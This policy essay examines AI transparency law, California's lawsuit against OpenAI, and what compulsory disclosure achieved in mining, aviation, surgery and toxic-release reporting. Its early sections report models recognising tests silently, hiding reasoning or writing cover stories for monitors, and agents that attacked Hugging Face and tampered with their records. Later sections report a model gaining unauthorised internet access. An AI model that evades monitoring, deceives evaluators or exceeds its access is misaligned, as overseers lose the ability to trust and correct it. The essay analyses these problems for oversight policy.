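Companies can partly correct for this by reporting how often a model seems to know it is being tested. The simplest way to measure this is to count how often the model mentions the test, but Mythos 5 often recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. The favourable findings in Claude Opus 5's July card are reassuring only to the extent that the model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it.

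Safety researchers have also relied on models' written reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models produce before they answer or act. If a model plans something harmful in that text, a person or a monitoring program can detect the plan and stop it. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide their reasoning altogether or write a "cover story" for the people watching. Sam Manning of GovAI said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to alter the record of their reasoning, according to Gioino. Chan added the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

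These two problems make each other worse. When a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks staged, testers know to distrust the result. If it stops writing this down, they lose the warning but still have the good score. A developer could then truthfully report that it had found no sign of deception, and an official would not know whether the model was honest or the company could no longer detect deception. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how well their internal models do on tests of both problems. These scores would help an official judge how far to trust the other results, though they would not remove either problem.

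### SB 53 in its first year

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a developer under SB 53 or found one in breach of it. This is weak evidence that developers complied, because the companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the question. The closest thing to a test of SB 53 is a case California brought under two older laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office was also monitoring whether the whole AI industry complied with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of assuring the public that it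 tested its models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also states that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

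The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 may have fitted the facts badly, because it counts an ordinary loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements by any business, whether or not anyone was hurt. However, Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies are part of its published safety framework, the same facts might support a claim under SB 53.

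The fines in the suit could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations differently. OpenAI has much more to lose if the court makes it change how it tests models or give up profits.

California and OpenAI also disagree about how much the company has disclosed. In September OpenAI published an incident-reporting framework, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Two months later, the state alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and had refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI denied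 stonewalling and said it had briefed Bonta's office several times, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account. A settlement before trial could keep much of it private.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". The request came a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when the existing law would have been hard to defend.

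### How could officials learn more?

A standard format would make reports easier to compare. It could require every developer to give results with and without safeguards, the number of attempts, and how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Bowen and colleagues also want standard test methods, which would help officials compare different companies' models. But a fixed test soon goes out of date, and developers can train their models to pass it, so it is safer to standardise what companies report than how they test.

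Confidential reports would give officials details that companies cannot safely publish, such as how their security works or what a model can do without safeguards. But confidentiality would not make those details more accurate, and it would keep outside researchers from spotting mistakes. Bonta's dispute with OpenAI suggests that a general duty to cooperate is not enough. A law would have to list what companies must hand over, and someone in government would need to understand the material.

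Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal systems can check its claims directly. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around unreleased classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The companies could not have reported these weaknesses themselves, because they did not know about them. But they chose to allow the checks and could stop. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks, and all of them got 0% for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

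Stelling and colleagues observe that without a compliance audit, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is more or less careful than its document suggests. An auditor might also have noticed whether OpenAI was monitoring its tests as closely as it claimed. But auditors will find little if a company's commitments are vague.

Whistleblower protection can bring out facts that disclosure forms and audits miss. The people who spoke to Mills knew about models that had no system card, and said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. Because they spoke anonymously to a reporter, outsiders could not easily question them or see their evidence. Legal protection would make it safer for them to take documents to a regulator. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous To Release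 Safely*. But employees can report only what they have noticed, and one researcher warned Mills that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

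## What has compulsory disclosure achieved in other industries?

California's AI transparency law has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show how compulsory disclosure changes a company. Other industries have had such duties for much longer. American factories have reported their toxic releases since the late 1980s, and New York began publishing death rates from heart surgery in 1990. Researchers who studied how companies, doctors and officials responded found that disclosure sometimes made people safer, but in other cases led surgeons to refuse patients who needed an operation.

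### When disclosure changes behaviour

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure rules from many fields and concluded that publishing information achieves little by itself. People must understand the information, have it when they make a decision, and choose differently because of it. Whoever disclosed the information must then notice the change and respond by reducing the danger.

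Restaurants in Los Angeles County post a hygiene grade where customers can see it. Diners can understand the grade without training and eat elsewhere if it is poor, and owners can earn a better one by cleaning the kitchen. But the grades also affected how inspectors scored restaurants. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) cites a study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, which found that inspectors became more likely to give scores just above the cut-off for a better grade once they knew that customers would see the grades.

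Few people will read a system card before choosing a chatbot, so the effect of disclosure about frontier models depends mostly on officials, investors, journalists and large business customers. They can understand more of it than an ordinary user, but not all of them can act on it.

### Toxic releases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires factories to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land, but it does not limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

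Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. EPA's *Keeping Track of Toxics Through TRI* credits the programme with "dramatic reductions" in the use and discharge of toxic substances. More recent figures depend heavily on the starting year. Releases in 2021 were 10% lower than in 2012 (EPA, 2023), while releases in 2022 were 21% lower than in 2013, despite a 1% rise since 2021 (EPA, 2024). Between 2013 and 2022, manufacturers' releases fell by 9% while the value they added to the economy grew by 14%, so they released about a fifth less per dollar of value added.

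These figures don't show how much of the fall disclosure caused. Every large plant in the covered industries had to report from the start, so researchers had no similar plants to compare them with, and other environmental laws were changing at the same time. Stock-market studies give better evidence that disclosure mattered. James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen then found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. The fall in share price may have pushed them to act, although companies with unexpectedly high emissions may also have had the cheapest cuts available.

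The inventory can also exaggerate a fall in pollution, because firms that handle less of a chemical don't have to report. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Toxics Release Inventory*, a firm must report only if it has at least ten employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way. Suppose ten plants each process 26,000 pounds of a chemical and release 1,000 pounds. The next year, two of them process 24,000 pounds each, and their releases fall in proportion, to about 923 pounds each. Those two no longer have to report, so the published total drops by 20%, from 10,000 pounds to 8,000, although actual releases have fallen by only about 1.5%.

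Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts may have come from plants that no longer had to report. That leaves at least 60% of the decline after correcting for this effect. People who used the data to sort plants into four groups, from cleanest to dirtiest, could put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time. The rankings are therefore less reliable than the overall decline, which matters because residents and investors use them to decide which company to put pressure on.

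AI transparency laws have a similar weakness, since a developer that trained its models more efficiently could drop below the computing threshold without making anyone safer. Unlike factories' chemical releases, though, AI companies' test results are rarely comparable. A pound of benzene is the same at every plant, so a reader can add up the releases and compare them.

The inventory's critics also object to its cost. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010), a paper from the same free-market institute, cites estimates of up to nearly $1 billion a year. An electric utility may have to file a separate form for each of 30 chemicals at each plant. Frontier developers are few and release only a handful of major models a year, so their paperwork should cost far less in total.

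### Mine safety and its price

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank financial reform law. The section required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger at a mine, the company also had to file a separate notice within four business days.

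Anyone could already look up these records on a government website, though it was hard to work out which company owned which mine. The law added almost no new facts, but it put the existing ones in documents that investors read and executives must certify.

Christensen and colleagues compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to disclose with about 23,500 whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. After the law took effect, safety violations cited per hour of inspection fell by 11% and serious injuries fell by 13% at the disclosing mines, relative to the others. Serious injuries were those that killed a worker, caused permanent disability or kept someone off work for at least a week.

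The improvement came with lower productivity. Coal mines, the only ones with suitable data, produced 7.1% less coal per hour of work. Christensen and colleagues assumed a wage of $25 an hour and an output of four tons an hour, sold at $50 a ton. On those figures, wages are 12.5% of revenue, and the lost output raises labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Filling in the reports cost very little, because owners could copy the data from the government's website. Most of the expense seems to have come from working more safely. An AI transparency law that changed how developers work would likewise cost them more than the paperwork alone.

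The study tests the most obvious alternative explanations for the fall in citations. Minor citations, which owners did not have to disclose, fell too, which suggests that inspectors had not just become more lenient once severe citations had to appear in financial reports. Listed and private companies had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that followed a similar accident, so the disaster itself probably did not frighten listed companies more. These checks make disclosure the most likely cause, though they cannot rule out every other difference between listed and private owners.

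Investors seem to have provided part of the pressure. When a company filed its first notice of imminent danger, its shares fell about 2% on average over two days, compared with about 0.5% for later notices. Before the law, when inspectors' orders appeared only on the website, share prices hardly moved. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings after such notices, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. But the share-price results are only weakly significant, and three-quarters of the companies never filed a notice. Some managers may have acted because they now had to sign off on the safety record every quarter, or because it embarrassed them.

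For AI, the study suggests that where a finding appears can matter as much as whether it is public. A result in the middle of a long system card might have more effect if it appeared in a short statement that the chief executive had to certify. But an AI developer's published record depends mostly on what the developer chooses to look for, unlike the safety record of an underground mine, which government inspectors visit at least four times a year.

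### The patients surgeons turned away

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began a similar programme that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases would not automatically look bad.

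New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, a drop of 41%, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). But the rate covers only patients who have the operation, so a surgeon can lower it either by operating better or by turning away patients who seem likely to die. Adjusting the rate doesn't fully solve this problem, because no adjustment captures everything a surgeon notices about a patient.

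Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Ninety have a 2% chance of dying if she operates. The other ten are sicker in ways that don't appear in the state's data, and have a 20% chance of dying with the operation and a 40% chance without it. If she operates on everyone, 3.8 patients die on average, and her published death rate is 3.8%. If she turns the ten away, her published rate falls to 2%, but the average number of deaths rises to 5.8.

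*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this effect in elderly heart-attack patients, including those who had no surgery. It compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. Bypass surgery became more common in the two states, but only for healthier patients. Patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack did worse. The share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point. Hospital spending rose by about 3–4%.

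The one benefit was that more of the sickest heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably treated them better. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. Leivaditis and colleagues describe another survey, which asked New York surgeons about two patients with the same risk of dying. Two-thirds were less willing to perform a bypass, which would count in the published figures, than to repair a torn aorta, which would not.

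Later research is more favourable to public reporting. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 27 studies, most of which found benefits. Across the ten with enough data on deaths to pool, mortality was 15% lower with public reporting. The studies varied widely, though, and many only compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began. One study compared deaths after another heart procedure in New York, which published its results, with those in Michigan, which did not. New York's death rate was little more than half of Michigan's, but its doctors were treating healthier patients, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

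Public reporting also seems to work even when the public makes little use of it. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a study of heart surgery in England, notes evidence that patients generally do not use published results when they make decisions. Campanella and colleagues report that in Ontario the death rate fell by 29% after hospitals began receiving their results in confidence, and did not fall further once the results became public. Doctors probably respond to seeing their own results beside those of their peers, though the death rate may have stopped falling because the easiest improvements had already been made. AI developers might learn in the same way from confidential comparisons, if they ran tests similar enough to compare.

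AI developers face a similar temptation to avoid hard tests, because a company that gives its models harder tests can look worse than a less careful rival. Some places dealt with this problem in surgery by leaving patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts could not pump enough blood, out of the published figures. Surgeons then became less reluctant to treat them. AI regulators could let developers report their hardest tests in confidence.

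The comparison between surgeons and AI developers fails on the consequences of avoiding risk. A patient whom a surgeon turns away may die for lack of treatment, whereas a developer that withholds a dangerous model may be doing exactly what a regulator would want, provided it does not keep using the model internally without safeguards.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The following April the FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a programme for pilots and others to report hazards before they caused accidents, but hardly anyone took part. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that pilots did not trust the agency, which could punish them for what they reported. Many also believed it had manipulated data from an earlier cooperative study of near collisions.

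The FAA then asked NASA to run the system, which reopened in April 1976. NASA had no power to punish pilots and promised to keep their names secret. The FAA also agreed to waive discipline in most cases for everyone involved in a reported incident. Aviation groups now urged their members to take part.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the present version. A pilot sends NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. NASA contacts her if it needs more details, returns the stamped strip as proof that she filed, and removes any other identifying details from the report. It then analyses the report and warns the FAA of urgent hazards. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

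The FAA may still learn of the mistake from another source and find that the pilot broke a rule. In that case it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- the violation was accidental
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA had not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years
- she filed her report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it

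This immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to be candid. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from AOPA, a pilots' association, acknowledges that pilots often file to obtain the waiver. If the FAA finds out about a mistake, the pilot is protected only if she reported it. The exceptions prevent people from using a report to escape punishment for recklessness or crime.

In 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond tried to abolish what he called "blanket immunity" because he thought it interfered with enforcement. Aviation groups protested, and he compromised. Today's waiver is narrower than the original, since it protects only the person who files. The reporting system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the aviation website Boldmethod. Limited immunity is evidently enough to keep people reporting, though broader immunity might have produced more reports.

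The number of accidents the system has prevented is harder to establish, and most of the evidence consists of examples. In 1979, the system's warnings led a major airport to resurface a dangerously slippery runway. When evaluators asked that year whether the system had made flying safer, aviation groups said it had, but the FAA's answers were largely negative.

State AI laws resemble the FAA's unsuccessful 1975 scheme more than NASA's, because developers must report to the government that can punish them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may add to developers' distrust, since it relies partly on incidents the company reported itself. Another developer could decide to write less down. Waiving penalties for promptly reported near misses, such as an agent that staff caught trying to leave a test, might encourage candour. If the waiver followed aviation's terms, it would not cover the attack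 on Hugging Face, which did real damage.

Anonymity would be much harder to achieve in AI. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a technical description of an incident could easily reveal which company was responsible. NASA also takes reports from individuals, not airlines. The closest equivalent in AI would be a neutral body that took reports from AI companies' engineers and protected them from punishment by their employers. An FAA waiver does not protect pilots from punishment by theirs.

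### How biologists paused their own research

Scientists used a voluntary warning to obtain rules in the 1970s, soon after they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that the altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other leading researchers published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment and to think carefully before starting a third. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

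Researchers appear to have kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 of them, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. For the riskier experiments, scientists would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They considered a few experiments too dangerous to do. The NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

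Congress debated several bills on the subject but passed none. A university that ignored the NIH guidelines could lose its NIH funding, and companies generally followed them by choice. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s, as experiments revealed less danger than scientists had feared.

This is the closest precedent for what Anthropic hoped to achieve. The people who knew most about a technology warned of its dangers before it had hurt anyone, and they got rules that let the work continue. The rules also loosened as evidence came in, whereas Anthropic feared that AI regulation would be hard to remove. But the biologists did slow their research. The strictest part of the pause lasted about seven months, and some experiments waited much longer for approved laboratories and bacteria.

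AI companies would find it harder to do the same. In 1974 recombinant DNA was an academic subject with almost no commercial competition, and one public agency paid for much of the work. Frontier developers raise their own money and compete for customers, so no funder can impose conditions on all of them. Asilomar's organisers also left the hard questions of biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier among scientists who wanted to get back to work.

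### Did disclosure lead to stricter rules?

There is much less evidence that disclosure changes later regulation than that it changes conduct. Researchers can study conduct by comparing thousands of mines, but Congress passes a given law only once, so they have few comparable cases for studying regulation.

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best example. Its first reports showed industry releasing more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and supporters of tighter limits used the figure while Congress was revising the Clean Air Act in 1990. The figure probably helped them, but people had complained for years that the old rules on toxic air pollutants did not work, and Congress might have replaced those rules anyway.

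The inventory led more clearly to further disclosure requirements. According to the Mercatus Center, a think tank, the EPA later extended it to more industries and more than doubled the number of chemicals covered. The center thought the agency had not properly examined the benefits. In January 2001 the EPA cut the reporting threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100. A small disclosure duty can therefore grow without anyone showing that the additions are worthwhile, as critics of AI transparency laws fear.

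Governments can also weaken disclosure requirements after adopting them. In 2005 the EPA proposed raising the reporting thresholds for nearly all the chemicals in the inventory. Twelve state attorneys general, including those of New York, California and Illinois, objected that the existing rules worked. The agency adopted a version of the change the next year, and Congress reversed it in 2009. By then the inventory had users willing to defend it, including state officials who relied on the data. AI transparency laws may need similar defenders if developers lose interest in them.

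Evidence from mine safety supports the opposite conclusion. After the Upper Big Branch mine disaster, Congress could have paid for more inspections or raised fines for dangerous mines. Instead, it required disclosure, which was easy to add to a financial bill already moving through Congress. The requirement seems to have prevented injuries, but it gave mine inspectors no new powers.

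## Do disclosure and the rules that follow it slow AI development?

Disclosure can slow an industry. Coal mines produced 7.1% less per hour of work after their owners had to publish safety records. AI transparency laws have not visibly slowed development so far. The paperwork costs a large developer very little, and no law in force makes a company wait for permission to release a model. At Anthropic, at least, models have improved faster since the first state law took effect. Training stopped several times in 2026, but mostly because of accidents and worrying test results. By the autumn, the heads of several leading companies wanted progress to slow, so it is no longer obvious that regulation should avoid slowing it.

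### What does compliance cost?

California has no official estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The Legislature's fiscal analysis covers the state's own costs, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules.

A researcher at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, used leading language models to estimate the work of complying with New York's RAISE Act. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. The estimates were based on the bill before legislators softened it, so the final law may take less work.

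The method is also shaky. When AEI tried it on a proposed federal rule on AI reporting, three models estimated the first year's work at 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, against an official estimate of 333. AEI concluded that officials underestimate such burdens, although one model's estimate was below the official figure and the other two differed from each other by a factor of three.

Even the highest estimate for New York, 2,810 hours, would cost only $562,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. That is about 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where most of the duties begin.

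The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest European proposals would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $700,000 to $13.4 million for a $1 billion model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, and it made this estimate before they agreed on the final Act. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the EU's code of practice gives no figure and states only that assessing and reducing serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

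These estimates leave out much of what a careful developer spends on safety. Suppose that testers, outside evaluators, lawyers and extra security together cost $25 million a year, an assumed figure chosen to be far above the estimates for paperwork. That is about 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $47 billion, a negligible expense, but 5% for one that earns $500 million. The smaller company could have hired 50 more engineers at $500,000 each with that money, so the rules might slow its research as well as raise its costs.

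Carrying out safety measures can cost much more than disclosing them. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If those models took up a tenth of a company's computing, monitoring would add 2% to the total. OpenAI also said that securing its research systems had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. A law that required every developer to monitor its agents this closely would therefore cost developers far more than SB 53, which requires them to describe their safeguards but lets them choose which ones to use.

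### Does a later release mean slower research?

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report by the day it releases a model, so a company that has not finished the report must wait. The tests behind the report can also take time, although companies ran such tests before any law required them. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a large investment round and rivals were preparing their own models, but he delayed the launch so the team could investigate, a decision he called "painful". After nearly a week the testers decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report.

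The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score, gives a rough idea of what such delays cost customers. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, has put recent growth in the best score at about 15 points a year. At that rate:

- a wait of 7 days equals about 0.3 points of progress
- a wait of 30 days equals about 1.2 points
- a wait of 90 days equals about 3.7 points

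If every release came 90 days late, customers would always use models about 3.7 points behind the ones they could otherwise have had. Because the delay would stay at 90 days, the gap would widen only if progress sped up. At 30 points a year, it would be about 7.4 points.

A developer's own staff can use a model for research as soon as it finishes training, without waiting for its release. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and found that the company had trained three models between July and October that it had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures came partly from informal polls on the company's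 chat system and are probably too high, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Still, the unreleased models were clearly helping with research before customers could use them.

Holding a model back can free computing power for research, because the company does not have to run the model for millions of users. But the company also earns less and learns less about how people use the model. A long delay could therefore slow research at a company that needs the revenue to pay for its next model, though a 30-day delay probably would not.

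### Has capability growth slowed since the laws took effect?

Development at Anthropic has sped up. In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

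Anthropic redacted parts of the report, and METR's researchers disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR takes no payment for such work beyond free use of the companies' models. The benchmarks measure well-specified tasks, so Anthropic may have made less progress on open-ended ones.

The blogger Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. An official who measured a law's effect from public releases could therefore mistake a company's decision to hold models back for slower research.

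Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, just before the acceleration began, and the law took effect three months later. A transparency law is very unlikely to have made models improve faster, so the timing is a good reason to distrust any simple comparison of the index before and after the law, including one that showed a slowdown.

Such a comparison cannot establish the laws' effect, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have progressed without them. The mine-safety study had thousands of unaffected mines for comparison, but every leading American developer is subject to SB 53, and Chinese developers differ in too many other ways, including their access to chips, to serve as a comparison group. The effect may also be too small to detect. If the laws had cut Anthropic's rate of progress by 5%, the speed-up without them would have been 2.0 instead of 1.9, and METR's confidence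 interval is far too wide to distinguish the two.

The figures rule out the claim that transparency laws would nearly halt frontier research, but these laws may still slow it modestly. The figures provide no evidence about mandatory testing or licensing, which no American state has tried.

### What stopped training in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their work several times in the second half of the year.

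| Month | What the company stopped | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face; early evidence of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's unauthorised access to the internet |
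| September | OpenAI: rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, not an incident |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Pretraining comes earlier, when the model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

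OpenAI paused in August because of both an incident and preliminary test evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, so the law may have made such evidence harder to ignore. But OpenAI gave the incident and the evidence as its reasons, and it had an obvious interest in preventing another attack. Weeks later, it began releasing Astra to a limited group of customers.

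The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. During the pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That decision delayed a release, but the company could keep studying the model.

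OpenAI later said in a blog post that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all progress at OpenAI had stopped during the pauses, it would have lost about one point on the Epoch index at the usual rate. The true loss was probably smaller, since some research continued throughout. But even a small loss can matter to a company whose closest rival is only weeks behind.

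Anthropic's delay was different because no accident forced it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price, but the rise does not suggest that investors expected the delay to ruin the company.

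Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Unlike a delayed release, this would make the company's own researchers wait, while customers could use the model at once.

The two-week wait may slow progress more than the six-week delay. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He projected that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run starts with better ones. The two-week wait applies to every new model and interrupts the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Lifland projected that if Anthropic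 kept to its two-week wait throughout a rapid take-off in AI capability, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated this would delay automated research by about two months and automated white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He assumed the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, an assumption he called generous. His estimates are medians of very wide distributions and depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development that nobody has been able to test. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable than the estimated length of the delays.

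Transparency laws explain at most a small part of the first of the four interruptions, and none of the other three. The one government action that took frontier models off the market in 2026, the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, relied on export law. Disclosure may have contributed less directly to OpenAI's pause. Once the attack on Hugging Face was public, OpenAI had to explain to customers, officials and its own staff why it should be allowed to carry on. Without disclosure, it might still have paused, but with less pressure to act quickly.

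### Can a warning make rivals go faster?

A company that announces a dangerous capability also tells its competitors that it is possible. They may put more money and staff into matching it. The race model suggests that knowing a rival's position can make a developer less careful as well as faster.

Anthropic takes the risk of speeding up other developers seriously when it decides what to publish. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company had redacted METR's account of what was driving Anthropic's faster progress partly because the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also acknowledged that the details were commercially sensitive, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason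 counted.

Rivals learned even from the redacted report that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at a leading competitor, and that METR had seen no major bottleneck that would stop it. A developer that had doubted whether automated research was worth the computing power now had a reason to invest in it. Whether any developer did so because of the report is unknown, and Anthropic's closest rivals were already trying to automate research. OpenAI, for example, was aiming to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

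Products probably spur rivals more than warnings do. A leading company gives its competitors more to catch up with, and Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic still tries to lead because other companies are more likely to copy the safety practices of a successful competitor. Amodei says he asks new hires who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, Anthropic is encouraging others to race in return for improvements that are too small.

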